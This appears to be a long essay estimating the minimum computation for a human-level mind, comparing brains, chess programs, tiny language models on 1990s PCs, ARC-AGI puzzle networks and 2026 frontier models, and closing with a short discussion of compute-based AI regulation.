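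With its million neurons, a bee learns which colours and scents lead to food and finds its way back to the hive. In experiments, bees have also learned to tell small numbers of objects apart, up to about four. Counting may use almost none of the brain. Researchers have built an artificial network of just four neurons that can do a similar task by taking in objects one after another, as a bee does when it flies along them. This reduces the computation needed, as does looking for a tennis ball in only a small window of an image. But the network receives a simple signal prepared in advance. A bee has to produce that signal from what it sees as it flies, which probably uses far more of its brain than counting does.

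Crows are better evidence about general intelligence, because they solve problems that look new to them. Some make hooks out of twigs to pull insects from holes, and some have learned to drop stones into a tube of water until floating food comes within reach. A crow's brain weighs ten grams or less, under a hundredth of a human's, but its weight understates its complexity. According to Slate Star Codex's *Neurons And Intelligence* (2019), birds have up to 200,000 neurons per milligram of brain, compared with about 25,000 in humans and 7,000 in elephants. Birds probably evolved such dense brains because flying animals have to stay light. At the highest density, ten grams of brain would hold two billion neurons, about a fiftieth of the human total.

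If Christiano is right about crows, science needs perhaps fifty times less computation. A fiftieth of Carlsmith's lowest mechanistic figure is still 2 × 10^11 FLOP/s, which would take nearly twenty thousand fast 386s.

People who have lost half of their cortex are a similar but less extreme example. Surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect one side of it to stop severe epilepsy, usually in children. Many of these patients grow up to talk, study and hold jobs, although they often have a weak hand and can't see one half of the visual field. They have roughly eight billion neurons working in the cortex instead of sixteen billion. So half the usual cortex can be enough for an adult's intellectual work, at least if it has had years to take over from the other half. But a factor of two is small compared with the uncertainty about how much computation the whole brain does.

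### What makes chess easier than most work

Chess shows how badly people can misjudge the computation a skill needs. A grandmaster concentrating as hard as possible, with a brain that does perhaps 10^15 operations per second, loses to a program that needs fewer than 10^8. At least one skill that people considered a test of intelligence can therefore be done with less computation by a factor of more than ten million. If the 386 figures are right, that is close to the factor of a hundred million that Minsky's claim requires.

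Chess suits a computer unusually well and, by Moravec's distinction, is closer to adding than to seeing. The rules never change, the board has only 64 squares, and a program can work out exactly what position each move will lead to. Someone planning a budget or writing to an angry customer has to guess how other people will react, which takes a great deal of knowledge about the world.

The clear result of a chess game also makes good programs easier to find. Hippke explains that after each change to Stockfish, its developers test the new version in thousands of very short games, because long ones would take too much time. If a test consisted of a thousand games that each lasted a minute on a 2020 PC, a fast 386 would need about fifteen years to examine as many positions. So Stockfish might make a 386 a world champion, but nobody could have developed it this way on 386s. The same may be true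 of a program with human-level intelligence.

Commenters on Christiano's question doubted that chess is typical of AI. One argued that chess programs progressed unusually steadily because they improved through many small tricks that work only in chess, while in other fields a single new idea has made an impossible task easy. Another pointed to KataGo, a neural-network Go program that plays at a strong amateur level on one processor core even when it barely looks ahead. Older Go programs can't reach that level even on large clusters of computers. Much of KataGo's strength comes from earlier training, which would have been hopeless on computers from twenty years ago.

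Neural networks also seem to suit old machines less well than hand-written programs. Hippke found that Leela Chess Zero, which uses a neural network, would reach a rating of about 3000 on a 200 MHz Pentium, but that Stockfish 8 needed only half as much computation to play that well. He adds that a large enough network might not run on an old computer at all.

The small size of chess programs is the hardest feature to extend to a whole mind. Suppose an adult's work consisted of ten thousand separate skills, and each fitted into 4 kilobytes as chess does. Together they would take up 41 megabytes, about the capacity of the hard disk in Compaq's first 386 computer, and the machine could load whichever one it needed. This is close to the mind that Minsky imagined. But someone would have to write ten thousand programs as good as the chess ones, plus another to choose among them, and most of the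 skills have no score that programmers could use to check whether a change had helped.

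## Language models on very small machines

A language model picks up many skills at once by learning to predict text, so nobody has to write ten thousand separate programs. Hobbyists have run tiny models that write simple children's stories on home computers from the early 1990s. As of 2026, models that can do much more still need at least a good laptop or an old server.

### Two operations per parameter

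A language model writes one token at a time, and English text has about four tokens for every three words. To choose each token, the model passes a list of numbers through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers by its parameters and adds up the results, so every parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition:

operations per token ≈ 2 × number of parameters

The rule leaves out the work of comparing each token with earlier ones, which is small for short texts. It applies to reading a question as well as writing an answer, since the model does the same arithmetic for every token.

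With carefully written code and one-byte parameters, a fast 386 could process about 1.3 million parameters per second, taking 25 clock cycles per parameter as a reasonable guess. The rate would be 5.5 million if each operation took one instruction, but the chip multiplies slowly. Multiplying two whole numbers takes 9 to 38 cycles, depending on their size, and the chip also has to fetch the numbers and add the result to a running total. Numbers with a fractional part take much longer to process. At fifty instructions per FLOP, a 386 without a coprocessor can process only 110,000 parameters per second.

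| Parameters | One instruction per operation | Whole numbers, slow multiplication | Fractions, no coprocessor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 260,000 | 21 tokens per second | 5 tokens per second | 2.4 seconds per token |
| 1 million | 5.5 tokens per second | 1.3 tokens per second | 9 seconds per token |
| 1 billion | 3 minutes per token | 13 minutes per token | 2.5 hours per token |

People speak at a little over three tokens per second. According to the middle column, the largest model that could generate text that fast on a 386 has about 400,000 parameters.

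A model that small fits in memory, but one with a billion one-byte parameters takes up a gigabyte, more than the disks that 386 owners had could hold. With a big enough disk, reading all the parameters at half a megabyte per second would take longer than doing the arithmetic. It would take 33 minutes per token, or about seven hours for a ten-word sentence.

A mind running at a thousandth of human speed would have about 300 seconds per token. In that time the 386 could read 150 million parameters from its disk and do the arithmetic on them.

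### Children's stories on a 486

Eldan and Li (2023) point out in *TinyStories* that earlier language models with about 125 million parameters could rarely write more than a few coherent words. They had the much larger models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short stories using only words that a typical three- or four-year-old understands, and trained small models on those stories. Models with fewer than ten million parameters then wrote stories several paragraphs long with almost perfect grammar. Even some models with a single layer could do this.

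Eldan and Li asked GPT-4 to grade the stories as a teacher would, for qualities such as grammar and creativity. GPT-4 had also written some of the training stories, so it may have favoured a style like its own. But anyone can read the graded stories and see that the sentences make sense.

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, later trained models with 260,000 to 110 million parameters on these stories. He also wrote llama2.c, a program of about 700 lines that runs them. It is written in plain C, a programming language from the 1970s, so people could adapt it to very old computers.

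In December 2024, the company EXO ran a Llama language model on a Windows 98 PC. EXO's *Running Llama on Windows 98* describes a machine with a Pentium II chip and 128 megabytes of memory, bought on eBay for £118.88. Tom's Hardware's *AI language model runs on a Windows 98 system with Pentium II* gives its clock speed as 350 MHz. EXO estimates that a version of Llama with a billion parameters would run on it at 0.0093 tokens per second, or nearly two minutes per token. EXO made this estimate by timing a piece of the model that fitted in memory and allowing for reading the rest from disk.

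Yeo (2025) adapted llama2.c to MS-DOS, the usual operating system of 386 machines, and compiled it to run on a 386 or newer. The slowest machine Yeo tested was a 66 MHz 486 with 32 megabytes of memory. A 33 MHz 386 has half the clock speed and needs at least twice as many clock cycles for most instructions. Even with a coprocessor, it would probably generate no more than one token every two seconds.

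Another DOS version, *vellm*, stores each parameter in about one byte instead of four, so the 15-million-parameter model needs only 20 megabytes of memory. Its developer had the AI system Claude Code write the whole program, then ran it on an 83 MHz Pentium chip that Intel sold as an upgrade for 486 machines.

| Machine | Parameters | Tokens per second |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 486, 66 MHz (Yeo) | 260,000 | 2.08 |
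| Pentium, 200 MHz (Yeo) | 260,000 | 15.32 |
| Pentium, 200 MHz (Yeo) | 15 million | 0.43 |
| Pentium upgrade chip, 83 MHz (*vellm*) | 15 million | 0.27 |
| Pentium upgrade chip, 83 MHz (*vellm*) | 42 million | 0.11 |
| Pentium II, 350 MHz (EXO) | 260,000 | 39.31 |
| Pentium II, 350 MHz (EXO) | 15 million | 1.03 |

The 15-million-parameter run on the 83 MHz chip took about 20 clock ticks per parameter, while Yeo's 486 took more than 120. A 386 takes more ticks per instruction than a Pentium, so the guess of 25 ticks per parameter is probably optimistic unless someone writes the program specially for the chip.

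The models write children's stories because they were trained on nothing else. EXO's machine wrote a story about someone called Sleepy Joe. The standard test for *vellm* begins "Once upon a time, there was a little girl named Lily" and takes twelve minutes to produce 200 tokens. The instructions recommend prompts that sound like the opening of a children's book.

Small chat models do worse. SupraLabs reports that someone ran its 50-million-parameter chat model on a 1 GHz Athlon, a home-computer chip from around 2000, at about 1.3 tokens per second. The user found it "somewhat silly and inconsistent".

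A language model consists almost entirely of its parameters. rdmsr's program in *sectorllm*, which runs the 260,000-parameter story model, takes up 1,356 bytes, about a third of the size limit in the four-kilobyte chess contest, and it starts before any operating system loads. It lacks parameters that encode knowledge beyond children's stories.

### A puzzle solver with seven million parameters

Telling a story takes little reasoning. A better test of reasoning is ARC-AGI, a series of puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle gives two or three examples of a grid before and after some change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles are meant to be easy for people and hard for AI.

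*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) describes the Tiny Recursive Model, a two-layer network with about seven million parameters. It solved 44.6% of the puzzles in one ARC-AGI-1 test set and 7.8% in the harder ARC-AGI-2. DeepSeek R1, a language model with 671 billion parameters, scored 15.8% and 1.3%.

The small network gets its results by using the same parameters over and over:

1. It starts with the puzzle grid, a draft answer and a scratchpad, which is a block of numbers with no fixed meaning.
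2. It updates the scratchpad six times, each time using the puzzle, the draft and the old scratchpad.
3. It updates the draft using the scratchpad.
4. It does steps 2 and 3 three times in all, which completes one round of improvement.
5. It takes the draft and the scratchpad into the next round, for up to 16 rounds.

That makes (6 + 1) × 3 × 16 = 336 runs of the network. In training, the program compares the draft with the right answer after every round, so the network learns to improve whatever draft it has. The two-layer version solved 87.4% of hard Sudoku puzzles, but a larger version with four layers solved only 79.5%. Jolicoeur-Martineau suspects that larger networks memorise the training puzzles when there are so few.

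But when the network answers a puzzle, it receives only the new grid and a code identifying the puzzle, not the puzzle's examples. It learned what to do with that code from the examples during training. Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (*Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, 2025) replaced the codes with a blank or with random ones, and the score of the version they tested fell from 40% to zero.

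ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* found the same limitation in the network's predecessor, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, which works only on puzzles whose codes were in its training data. ARC Prize, which runs the tests, retrained the model using only the examples from the 400 puzzles it would be tested on, leaving out 560 others, and the score dropped only from 41% to 31%. Most of the model's ability therefore came from training on those 400 puzzles, though the training data didn't include the test answers.

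The codes also take up a lot of memory. The model has a separate code of 512 numbers for every rotated or recoloured variant of each puzzle. With 960 puzzles and about a thousand variants of each, the codes contain about 490 million numbers, seventy times as many as the network has parameters.

The model has to train again to take on new puzzles. In *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models*, McGovern (2025) gave a trained network 12,500 more training steps on new ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, and it solved 6.67% of a hidden set. This training, like any learning that happens during use, counts as part of running the model.

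Even without the training, few parameters doesn't mean little computation. A full-size grid has 900 squares, and the network uses its seven million parameters on each one, so

2 × 7 million × 900 squares × 336 runs ≈ 4 × 10^12 FLOP

That would take a fast 386 more than four days at one instruction per FLOP. In the official method, the model answers a thousand variants of each puzzle and the most common answer is chosen, which would take the 386 about twelve years. Some of this work may be unnecessary. Roye-Azar and colleagues got 29.25% from a single attempt. With voting, the model scored 38.25% after the first of its repeated updates and 40.5% after the last.

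The trade between memory and computation is clearer in an even smaller network, CompressARC, which has only 76,000 parameters and solves 20% of ARC-AGI-1 (ARC Prize, 2025). It starts from random numbers on every puzzle and learns from that puzzle alone, which takes about 20 minutes on an RTX 4070 graphics card. A fast 386 would need about a century to do the same work for each puzzle, assuming the card was fully busy for those 20 minutes.

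Researchers have since improved these networks without making them larger. Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026), in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, merged the draft and the scratchpad into one block of numbers, some of which change quickly and some slowly, and read the answer only from the slow ones. Their version reaches 50.0% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8.3% on ARC-AGI-2. It solves about 91% of the hard Sudokus, and nearly 97% with four times as many rounds. An ordinary search program can solve every Sudoku, even on a 386, but a programmer has to give it the rules, whereas the network learns them from a thousand puzzles.

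### A general model on a laptop

By 2026 a general language model that fits on a laptop could do far better on ARC-AGI than these specialised networks. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B has 27 billion parameters, which take up 13.5 gigabytes at four bits each. The model fits in a laptop with 32 gigabytes of memory but not in most phones. Its scores and the one for GPT-6.2 come from ARC Prize's list of results, and the scores for 2025 come from Jolicoeur-Martineau.

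| Model | Parameters | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tiny Recursive Model (2025) | 7 million | 44.6% | 7.8% |
| DeepSeek R1 (2025) | 671 billion | 15.8% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | not published | 37.0% | 4.9% |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 1.7 trillion | 66.7% | 16.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B (August 2026) | 27 billion | 87.5% | 42.4% |
| GPT-6.2 (November 2026) | not published | 98.5% | 95.8% |

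Qwen3.8-27B has about a sixtieth of Grok 4's parameters and easily beats it. Training on similar puzzles may explain part of the gain. ARC Prize noticed in 2025 that Gemini 3 used the puzzles' colour code correctly without being told it, and concluded that the model's training data probably included many such puzzles.

A model small enough to run on a laptop is still much too large for a 386. Qwen3.8-27B needs about 1.8 × 10^11 FLOP/s to write at the speed of speech, which would take about 16,000 fast 386s. Models like this also write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and the length varies widely. On one ARC puzzle, ARC Prize found that Gemini 3 Pro used 96 reasoning tokens, while a version set to reason harder used 138,000.

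Some models save computation by using only some of their parameters for each token. Google's Gemma 4 26B has 26 billion parameters but uses only about four billion for any one token. Findley (2026), in *Running Gemma 4 26B at 5 tokens/sec on a 13-year-old Xeon*, ran it on a server from 2013 that has no graphics card and cost less than $300. At 5.2 tokens per second, the model performs about 4 × 10^10 operations per second, the work of nearly 4,000 fast 386s.

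Smaller models seem to be much worse at exploring something unfamiliar. ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 with new games whose goals the player has to discover. GPT-6.2 scores 100% on the games. Claude Haiku 5.5, the small model in Anthropic's range, scores only 2.8% on them, though it scores 61.3% on ARC-AGI-2. Anthropic doesn't publish the sizes of its models, so this is only rough evidence about the effect of size.

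### How much a small model can know

Factual knowledge is also hard to fit into a small model. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured the limit by training models on artificial sets of facts whose size in bits they could calculate. The models stored about two bits per parameter, even when each parameter took up only one byte. At that rate a model with seven billion parameters can hold 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than English Wikipedia and textbooks contain together.

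*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) reports that Morris and colleagues later got a higher figure, about 3.6 bits per parameter. They separated what a model memorises from the general patterns it learns, and found that models memorise until they reach capacity.

A 286's 16 megabytes could hold nearly 17 million one-byte parameters if the program took up no space. At 2 to 3.6 bits each, the model would know

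17 million × 2 bits ≈ 4 megabytes, or 17 million × 3.6 bits ≈ 7.5 megabytes

That is 3 to 6% of Landauer's estimate of what an adult remembers. A person learning at Minsky's rate of two bits per second, twelve hours a day, would learn that much in one to two years. Mollica and Piantadosi's best guess is that knowing English would take up 1.5 megabytes of it.

Their figures also help explain why tiny models write such good sentences. They estimate that English grammar takes about 700 bits, while a model with 260,000 parameters can store at least 520,000 bits. Most of the information in a language is in its words, and the stories use very few of them.

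A model would need roughly 280 to 500 million parameters to hold everything in Landauer's estimate. To hold ten gigabytes, Byrnes's first limit, it would need 22 to 40 billion, about the size of the best laptop models. Even those are too small to hold much larger stores of facts. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cites an estimate by Lu and colleagues that a model would need about a trillion parameters to memorise all of Wikidata, a public database, even with a hundred passes through the data.

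### A small core that looks things up

Karpathy proposed in 2025 that a small model could work without most of this knowledge. His "cognitive core" would have a few billion parameters, and he later suggested that one billion might eventually be enough. It would be good at reasoning and using tools but would store few facts. It might recognise the name William the Conqueror but have to look up when his reign ended.

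Storing a model's facts in a compressed file on disk takes less space than storing them in a neural network's parameters. A network with one-byte parameters uses eight bits of memory to hold 2 to 3.6 bits of knowledge, while the file can use nearly all its bits. The file also requires no arithmetic until someone needs a fact from it.

By the two-bit rule, DeepSeek R1 can store 25 times as many facts as Qwen3.8-27B, yet it did far worse on ARC-AGI. So the ability to solve such puzzles can't depend mainly on how many facts a model holds. The Tiny Recursive Model solves some of these puzzles while holding no facts about the world, though it can't work out a new rule without more training.

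ARC Prize was more doubtful at the end of 2025. It judged that "current AI reasoning performance is tied to model knowledge", because AI systems could reliably automate a task only if the model already knew enough about the subject and could check its results. It said that separating knowledge from reasoning still needed new ideas. It can also be hard to know what to look up. For example, a doctor who has never heard of a disease won't search for it when a patient describes the symptoms.

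tsotchke, in *GPT2-BASIC*, has tried something similar on a tiny scale. The program is an assistant for DOS that combines a language model of 463,168 parameters with prepared answers and an index of facts on disk. It uses whole-number arithmetic and writes about 2.5 tokens per second on a simulated 66 MHz 486, though nobody has timed it on a real one. The model's vocabulary has 4,096 entries, and the two tables that translate them into numbers and back contain 85% of its parameters. That leaves about 70,000 for everything else, so the program falls back on the prepared answers and the index when the model's own writing is too weak.

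Looking things up also takes computation, because the model has to read whatever it finds. On a fast 386, a model with a million parameters would take about a hundred seconds to read a hundred words. Karpathy's billion-parameter core would need more than a day to read the same words, and it is about 2,500 times too large to write at the speed of speech on that chip. Nobody has shown that a network small enough to write that fast can reason about everyday subjects, even with an encyclopedia on the disk.

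## What the strongest systems of 2026 use, and how fast the requirement falls

Kimi K3.1 Pro, one of the most capable AI models that anyone can download, does about a million times as much arithmetic per second as a fast 386 when it writes at its normal pace. The Chinese company Moonshot published the model's parameters in November 2026, so outsiders can work out how much computation it uses. They can only estimate this for the strongest models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

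### Sixteen experts out of 896

K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses few of them at a time. Like the Gemma model that Findley ran on an old server, it is a mixture of experts, a network that contains many smaller networks and picks a few of them for each token. According to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*, the base model K3 picks 16 out of 896. The model card, *Kimi K3*, puts the number of parameters active for any one token at 104 billion, or about 4% of the total. At two operations per active parameter, that makes

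2 × 104 billion ≈ 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token

K3 generates about 62 tokens per second, which takes 1.3 × 10^13 FLOP/s. That is a sixth of what the 2023 gaming card can do and about an eightieth of Carlsmith's figure for the brain. Moonshot also offers a version of K3.1 Pro that runs two to three times faster.

The gaming card computes fast enough but has far too little memory. The parameters take up about 5.6 terabytes at two bytes each, or 1.4 terabytes at four bits each, as 问舟 (2026) reported in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. Even the smaller version would fill nearly sixty of the cards. Reading the active parameters 62 times a second would also require more than three times one card's memory bandwidth.

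On a fast 386, the arithmetic for one token would take more than five hours at one instruction per FLOP. Reading the active parameters from disk would take about 29 hours, and storing the whole model would require 35,000 disks of the kind used in Compaq's first 386 machine.

K3.1 Pro can do long stretches of skilled work. In a test described on Kimi, Moonshot's website for its models, it built a simulator for a walking human body with 402 muscles. It then ran experiments, worked out why the body kept falling over, and changed the controller until the body could walk for 11.2 seconds. It scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, just below Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. But it ranked only thirteenth in a comparison based on more than 17,500 sessions with real users.

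It's therefore debatable whether K3.1 Pro can do the full range of a capable adult's work. If it can, about 10^13 FLOP/s and 1.4 terabytes are enough for a human-level mind. Far less memory would probably do, because 1.4 terabytes is about eleven thousand times Landauer's estimate of what a person remembers.

### Estimating a model's size from what it knows

Anthropic and OpenAI don't publish the sizes of Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, their strongest public models at the end of 2026, but estimates for the companies' earlier models give a rough idea. Bojie Li's *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* estimated those sizes by testing how many obscure facts each model knew, such as the year a small museum opened or the research field of a little-known computer scientist. A model can't work out facts like these, so it has to store them.

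Li tested 93 models of known size and found that the score rises by about 16 percentage points for every tenfold increase in parameters. His published estimates fit the formula

score ≈ 0.24 + 0.16 × log10(parameters in billions)

Claude Fable 5 scored 80.5%, which implies about 3.5 trillion parameters, with a likely range of 1.1 to 11 trillion. The estimate for GPT-5.5 is about 4.7 trillion, with a range of 1.5 to 15 trillion. The estimates are especially uncertain at this size, because only two of the models Li used to set the scale have more than a trillion parameters. The method also underestimates the size of models that often refuse to answer. It gives Claude Opus 4.8 less than a fifth of the parameters of Opus 4.6, and Li thinks this is because the newer model refuses more often.

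The test also can't measure how many parameters a model uses for each token, because among mixture-of-experts models the score follows total size much more closely than active size. If Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have 1 to 15 trillion parameters, use 4% of them for each token as K3.1 Pro does, and write as fast as K3, they would need between 5 × 10^12 and 7 × 10^13 FLOP/s. All three assumptions are guesses, and the newer models could well be larger.

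This is how the systems compare when writing a single reply, rounded to powers of ten in the last three columns:

| System | FLOP/s | Compared with a fast 386 | Compared with the gaming card | Compared with the brain estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, at the speed of speech | 7 × 10^11 | 10^5 times | a hundredth | a thousandth |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, at K3's normal speed | 1.3 × 10^13 | 10^6 times | a tenth | a hundredth |
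| Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra (guess) | 5 × 10^12 to 7 × 10^13 | 10^6 to 10^7 times | a tenth to about the same | a hundredth to a tenth |

These figures understate the computation the models use in practice, because they leave out the reasoning a model writes before it answers and the many copies that may work on a hard task at once. But a person also thinks before speaking, so the speed of speech is a reasonable comparison for an ordinary conversation.

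### Training and childhood

Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token, two to process the token and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. The Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025) gives the figures for an earlier Moonshot model, which had 32 billion active parameters and learned from 15.5 trillion tokens:

6 × 32 billion × 15.5 trillion ≈ 3 × 10^24 FLOP

At 10^15 FLOP/s, a brain does about 6 × 10^23 FLOP in twenty years, or 630 million seconds. Training K2 took about five times as much computation. If the brain runs at 10^14 FLOP/s, which is Byrnes's figure, training K2 took about fifty times as much as the brain does in twenty years. The table below also includes a guess for K3, assuming it was trained on as many tokens as K2.

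| Learning | FLOP | Years on the gaming card | Years on a fast 386 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Childhood, brain at 10^13 FLOP/s | 6 × 10^21 | 2.4 | 18 million |
| Childhood, brain at 10^14 FLOP/s | 6 × 10^22 | 24 | 180 million |
| Childhood, brain at 10^15 FLOP/s | 6 × 10^23 | 240 | 1.8 billion |
| Kimi K2 | 3 × 10^24 | 1,100 | 9 billion |
| Kimi K3 (guess) | 10^25 | 3,700 | 28 billion |

K2 learned from vastly more language than any child. Someone listening to speech day and night would need about 150,000 years to hear 15.5 trillion tokens. A child who heard speech nonstop for twenty years would get about two billion, so by the higher brain estimate a child does over a thousand times more computation for each token than K2 did. (Much of that goes on seeing and moving, which K2 didn't have to learn.)

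This helps explain why AI takes so much more computation to train than to run, a puzzle Byrnes raised. Training K2 took as much computation as having it write at the speed of speech for about 440,000 years, whereas Byrnes's figure for a person was 20 years.

In an addition to *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes reports an explanation from Carl Shulman, a researcher on the future of AI. A network as large as the brain would ideally learn for millions of years, but early humans died of other causes long before that. Byrnes thinks this is partly true but doubts that it explains most of the gap. He doesn't think the brain's memory is large enough for that much learning, and people's skills often stop improving after far less practice.

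### Why price is not computation

Roodman and Bye (2026) report in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a fixed test score has fallen about 13-fold per year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents per question. Less than eighteen months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents per question.

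The full study, *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), covers five tests of mathematics, science and games. The price of reaching a given score fell 16- to 19-fold per year on mathematics and 7- to 10-fold per year on game-like puzzles. It fell fastest, at 75-fold per year, just after a model first reached that score, and slowed to 4.7-fold per year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge extra for a new ability until competitors catch up.

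Given that explanation, the 13-fold figure can't be used to measure how fast the floor is falling, or even how fast the best known programs are approaching it. If a company accepts a smaller profit or buys cheaper chips, its price falls but its model does just as much arithmetic as before. A reader, Nils Lehr, pointed out under the article that investors' money has let AI companies sell at a loss. Such price cuts wouldn't help someone with a 386, who needs a program that takes fewer operations.

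Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, tried to separate these causes. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a test by the lowest price anyone charged for them, and found that the cost of a given score fell 5- to 10-fold per year between April 2024 and November 2025. They then looked only at open models, which any company can run, so competition limits profits. After dividing out the falling price of hardware, they estimated that the programs themselves became about three times as efficient each year.

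At the same time, the cost of running the best models rose between 3- and 18-fold per year. Each new record took a larger model or more reasoning. When Gundlach and colleagues held the cost of running the science test constant, scores improved only about half as fast.

### Half the parameters every 3.3 months

A faster trend comes from counting parameters instead of dollars. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, define a model's density as

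density = parameters a reference model would need for the same score ÷ parameters the model actually has

To find the numerator, they trained six small reference models, with 5 million to 828 million parameters, on different amounts of text. They used the results to estimate how well larger models of the same design would predict correct answers, and used existing open models to convert those estimates into test scores. They applied the method to 29 open models and found that the highest density doubled about every 3.3 months, which is a twelvefold increase per year. For example, a model with 2.4 billion parameters matched one with 7 billion that had come out four months earlier.

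The trend doesn't hold for factual knowledge. Li compared 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, and found no clear sign that newer models do better on questions about obscure facts than older ones of the same size. If knowledge followed the densing law, scores on his test would have risen by about 15 percentage points per year at a fixed size. Skill did improve over the same years, with models of a fixed size gaining about two points per month on the science test that Roodman and Bye used.

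Some of the apparent progress in skill may not be real. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* points out that small models trained to imitate larger ones do unusually well on standard tests but seem more brittle in general. It also argues that below some number of parameters, a model probably can't work well as a general agent, however people train it. Nobody has established that number.

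### Gains that appear only at large scale

Better methods help some machines more than others. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) compared over two hundred models and estimated that training became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tried to find out which inventions were responsible by removing the improvements from a small modern network one at a time and measuring how much extra training it needed to do as well as before.

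Together, the improvements they tested gave only about an eightfold gain at this scale over an LSTM, an older type of network. Even with generous allowances for inventions they hadn't tested, such as mixtures of experts and better training data, the total gain stayed below a hundredfold.

Much of the missing progress came from the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which replaced the LSTM after 2017. Its advantage grows with the amount of computation. In the experiments, it needed about 8 times less computation than an LSTM to reach a modest level of accuracy and 29 times less to reach a higher one. Extending the trend to the largest training runs of 2023 gives a factor of about 350 for an early transformer, and the other changes bring the total to 3,360. That total is still short of 22,000, and it depends on extrapolating from networks with at most 29 million parameters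 to ones thousands of times larger.

For training runs of 10^16 FLOP, the same research suggests that eleven years of better methods brought only about a twentyfold improvement, less than ten years of better hardware brought. A run of that size would take a fast 386 about 29 years. Hippke found that a modern chess program's advantage also shrank on machines as slow as a 386.

This makes training a mind on old hardware look less feasible, but these experiments don't set a minimum for running the finished program.

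The measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline. Ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers appear to become 63% more efficient each year when compared with an LSTM, but they stay twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer. Rapid measured progress in the past therefore doesn't guarantee that next year's programs will need less computation than this year's.

### A 386 in 2033?

Suppose we extend the densing law anyway. By the estimate for whole-number arithmetic, a fast 386 can run a model of about 400,000 parameters at the speed of speech. K3.1 Pro has seven million times as many, so the number of parameters needed to match it would have to halve about 23 times. At 3.3 months per halving, a 386 would match K3.1 Pro in early 2033.

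But a model of 400,000 parameters can store at most about 180 kilobytes, at 3.6 bits per parameter, and Mollica and Piantadosi's best guess is that knowing English takes 1.5 megabytes. The trend therefore implies that a model in 2033 would match K3.1 Pro without room for an ordinary vocabulary. If the trend continued, a single parameter would be enough to match it by the spring of 2038.

The trend must stop somewhere, but the data don't show where. Xiao and colleagues measured models with billions of parameters over less than two years. The projected date for reaching a 386 also depends on which trend we choose. K3.1 Pro running at the speed of speech does about 63,000 times as much arithmetic as a fast 386. If the requirement fell threefold per year, that gap would close in 2036, but it would never close if no human-level program can run on a 386.

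### Why nobody is trying

A company that halves the computation it needs usually uses the freed capacity to make a better model. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* treats more computation, in both training and use, as the fundamental reason AI becomes more capable. K3.1 Pro is the same size as K3 but had much more training after the base model was finished, and it scored 61% on Moonshot's test of long programming tasks, compared with 56% for K3. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

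Developers work hard on efficiency, but they want models that are cheap to run in their own data centres. K3.1 Pro keeps 2.8 trillion parameters in memory so that it can use a well-chosen 4% of them. This works well on a cluster with terabytes of fast memory. A program for a 386 would have to save memory as well as computation, so much of the industry's work on efficiency wouldn't help such a program.

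Large networks also learn more easily than small ones. If the extra room mostly holds false hypotheses, as Byrnes suggests, compressing the trained network should give a small model that is just as good. But Xiao and colleagues found that the usual ways of shrinking a model, by cutting out parameters or training a smaller model to imitate it, mostly produced models with a lower density than the original. Either large models use most of their parameters, or developers don't yet know how to find the ones that matter.

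Finally, research costs more than computation. Suppose ten engineers cost $5 million a year. At 0.04 cents per question, the same money would buy more than twelve billion answers to science questions from a 2026 model. The engineers would have to save an enormous amount of computation to be worth hiring, and prices are falling quickly without them. Nobody earns anything by making a model run on a chip from 1985, so the lack of a human-level program for such a chip is only weak evidence that one can't exist.

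### Rules based on computing power

Some proposals for controlling AI would regulate only large computers or large training runs. Low computing requirements would undermine them, because dangerous systems could run on machines that nobody monitors. Byrnes notes that about 130,000 RTX 4090 cards had apparently been sold by January 2023, mostly to people with gaming PCs. He thinks limiting who can train a model wouldn't help much either, because somebody would eventually leak the trained parameters, and adapting them takes far less computation than training from scratch. *Thoughts on Hardware limits to Prevent AGI?* adds that people can connect many small computers, so a legal limit would have to be perhaps a thousand times lower than the level thought to be dangerous. If a 386 were enough, such a limit would ban almost every computer in existence.

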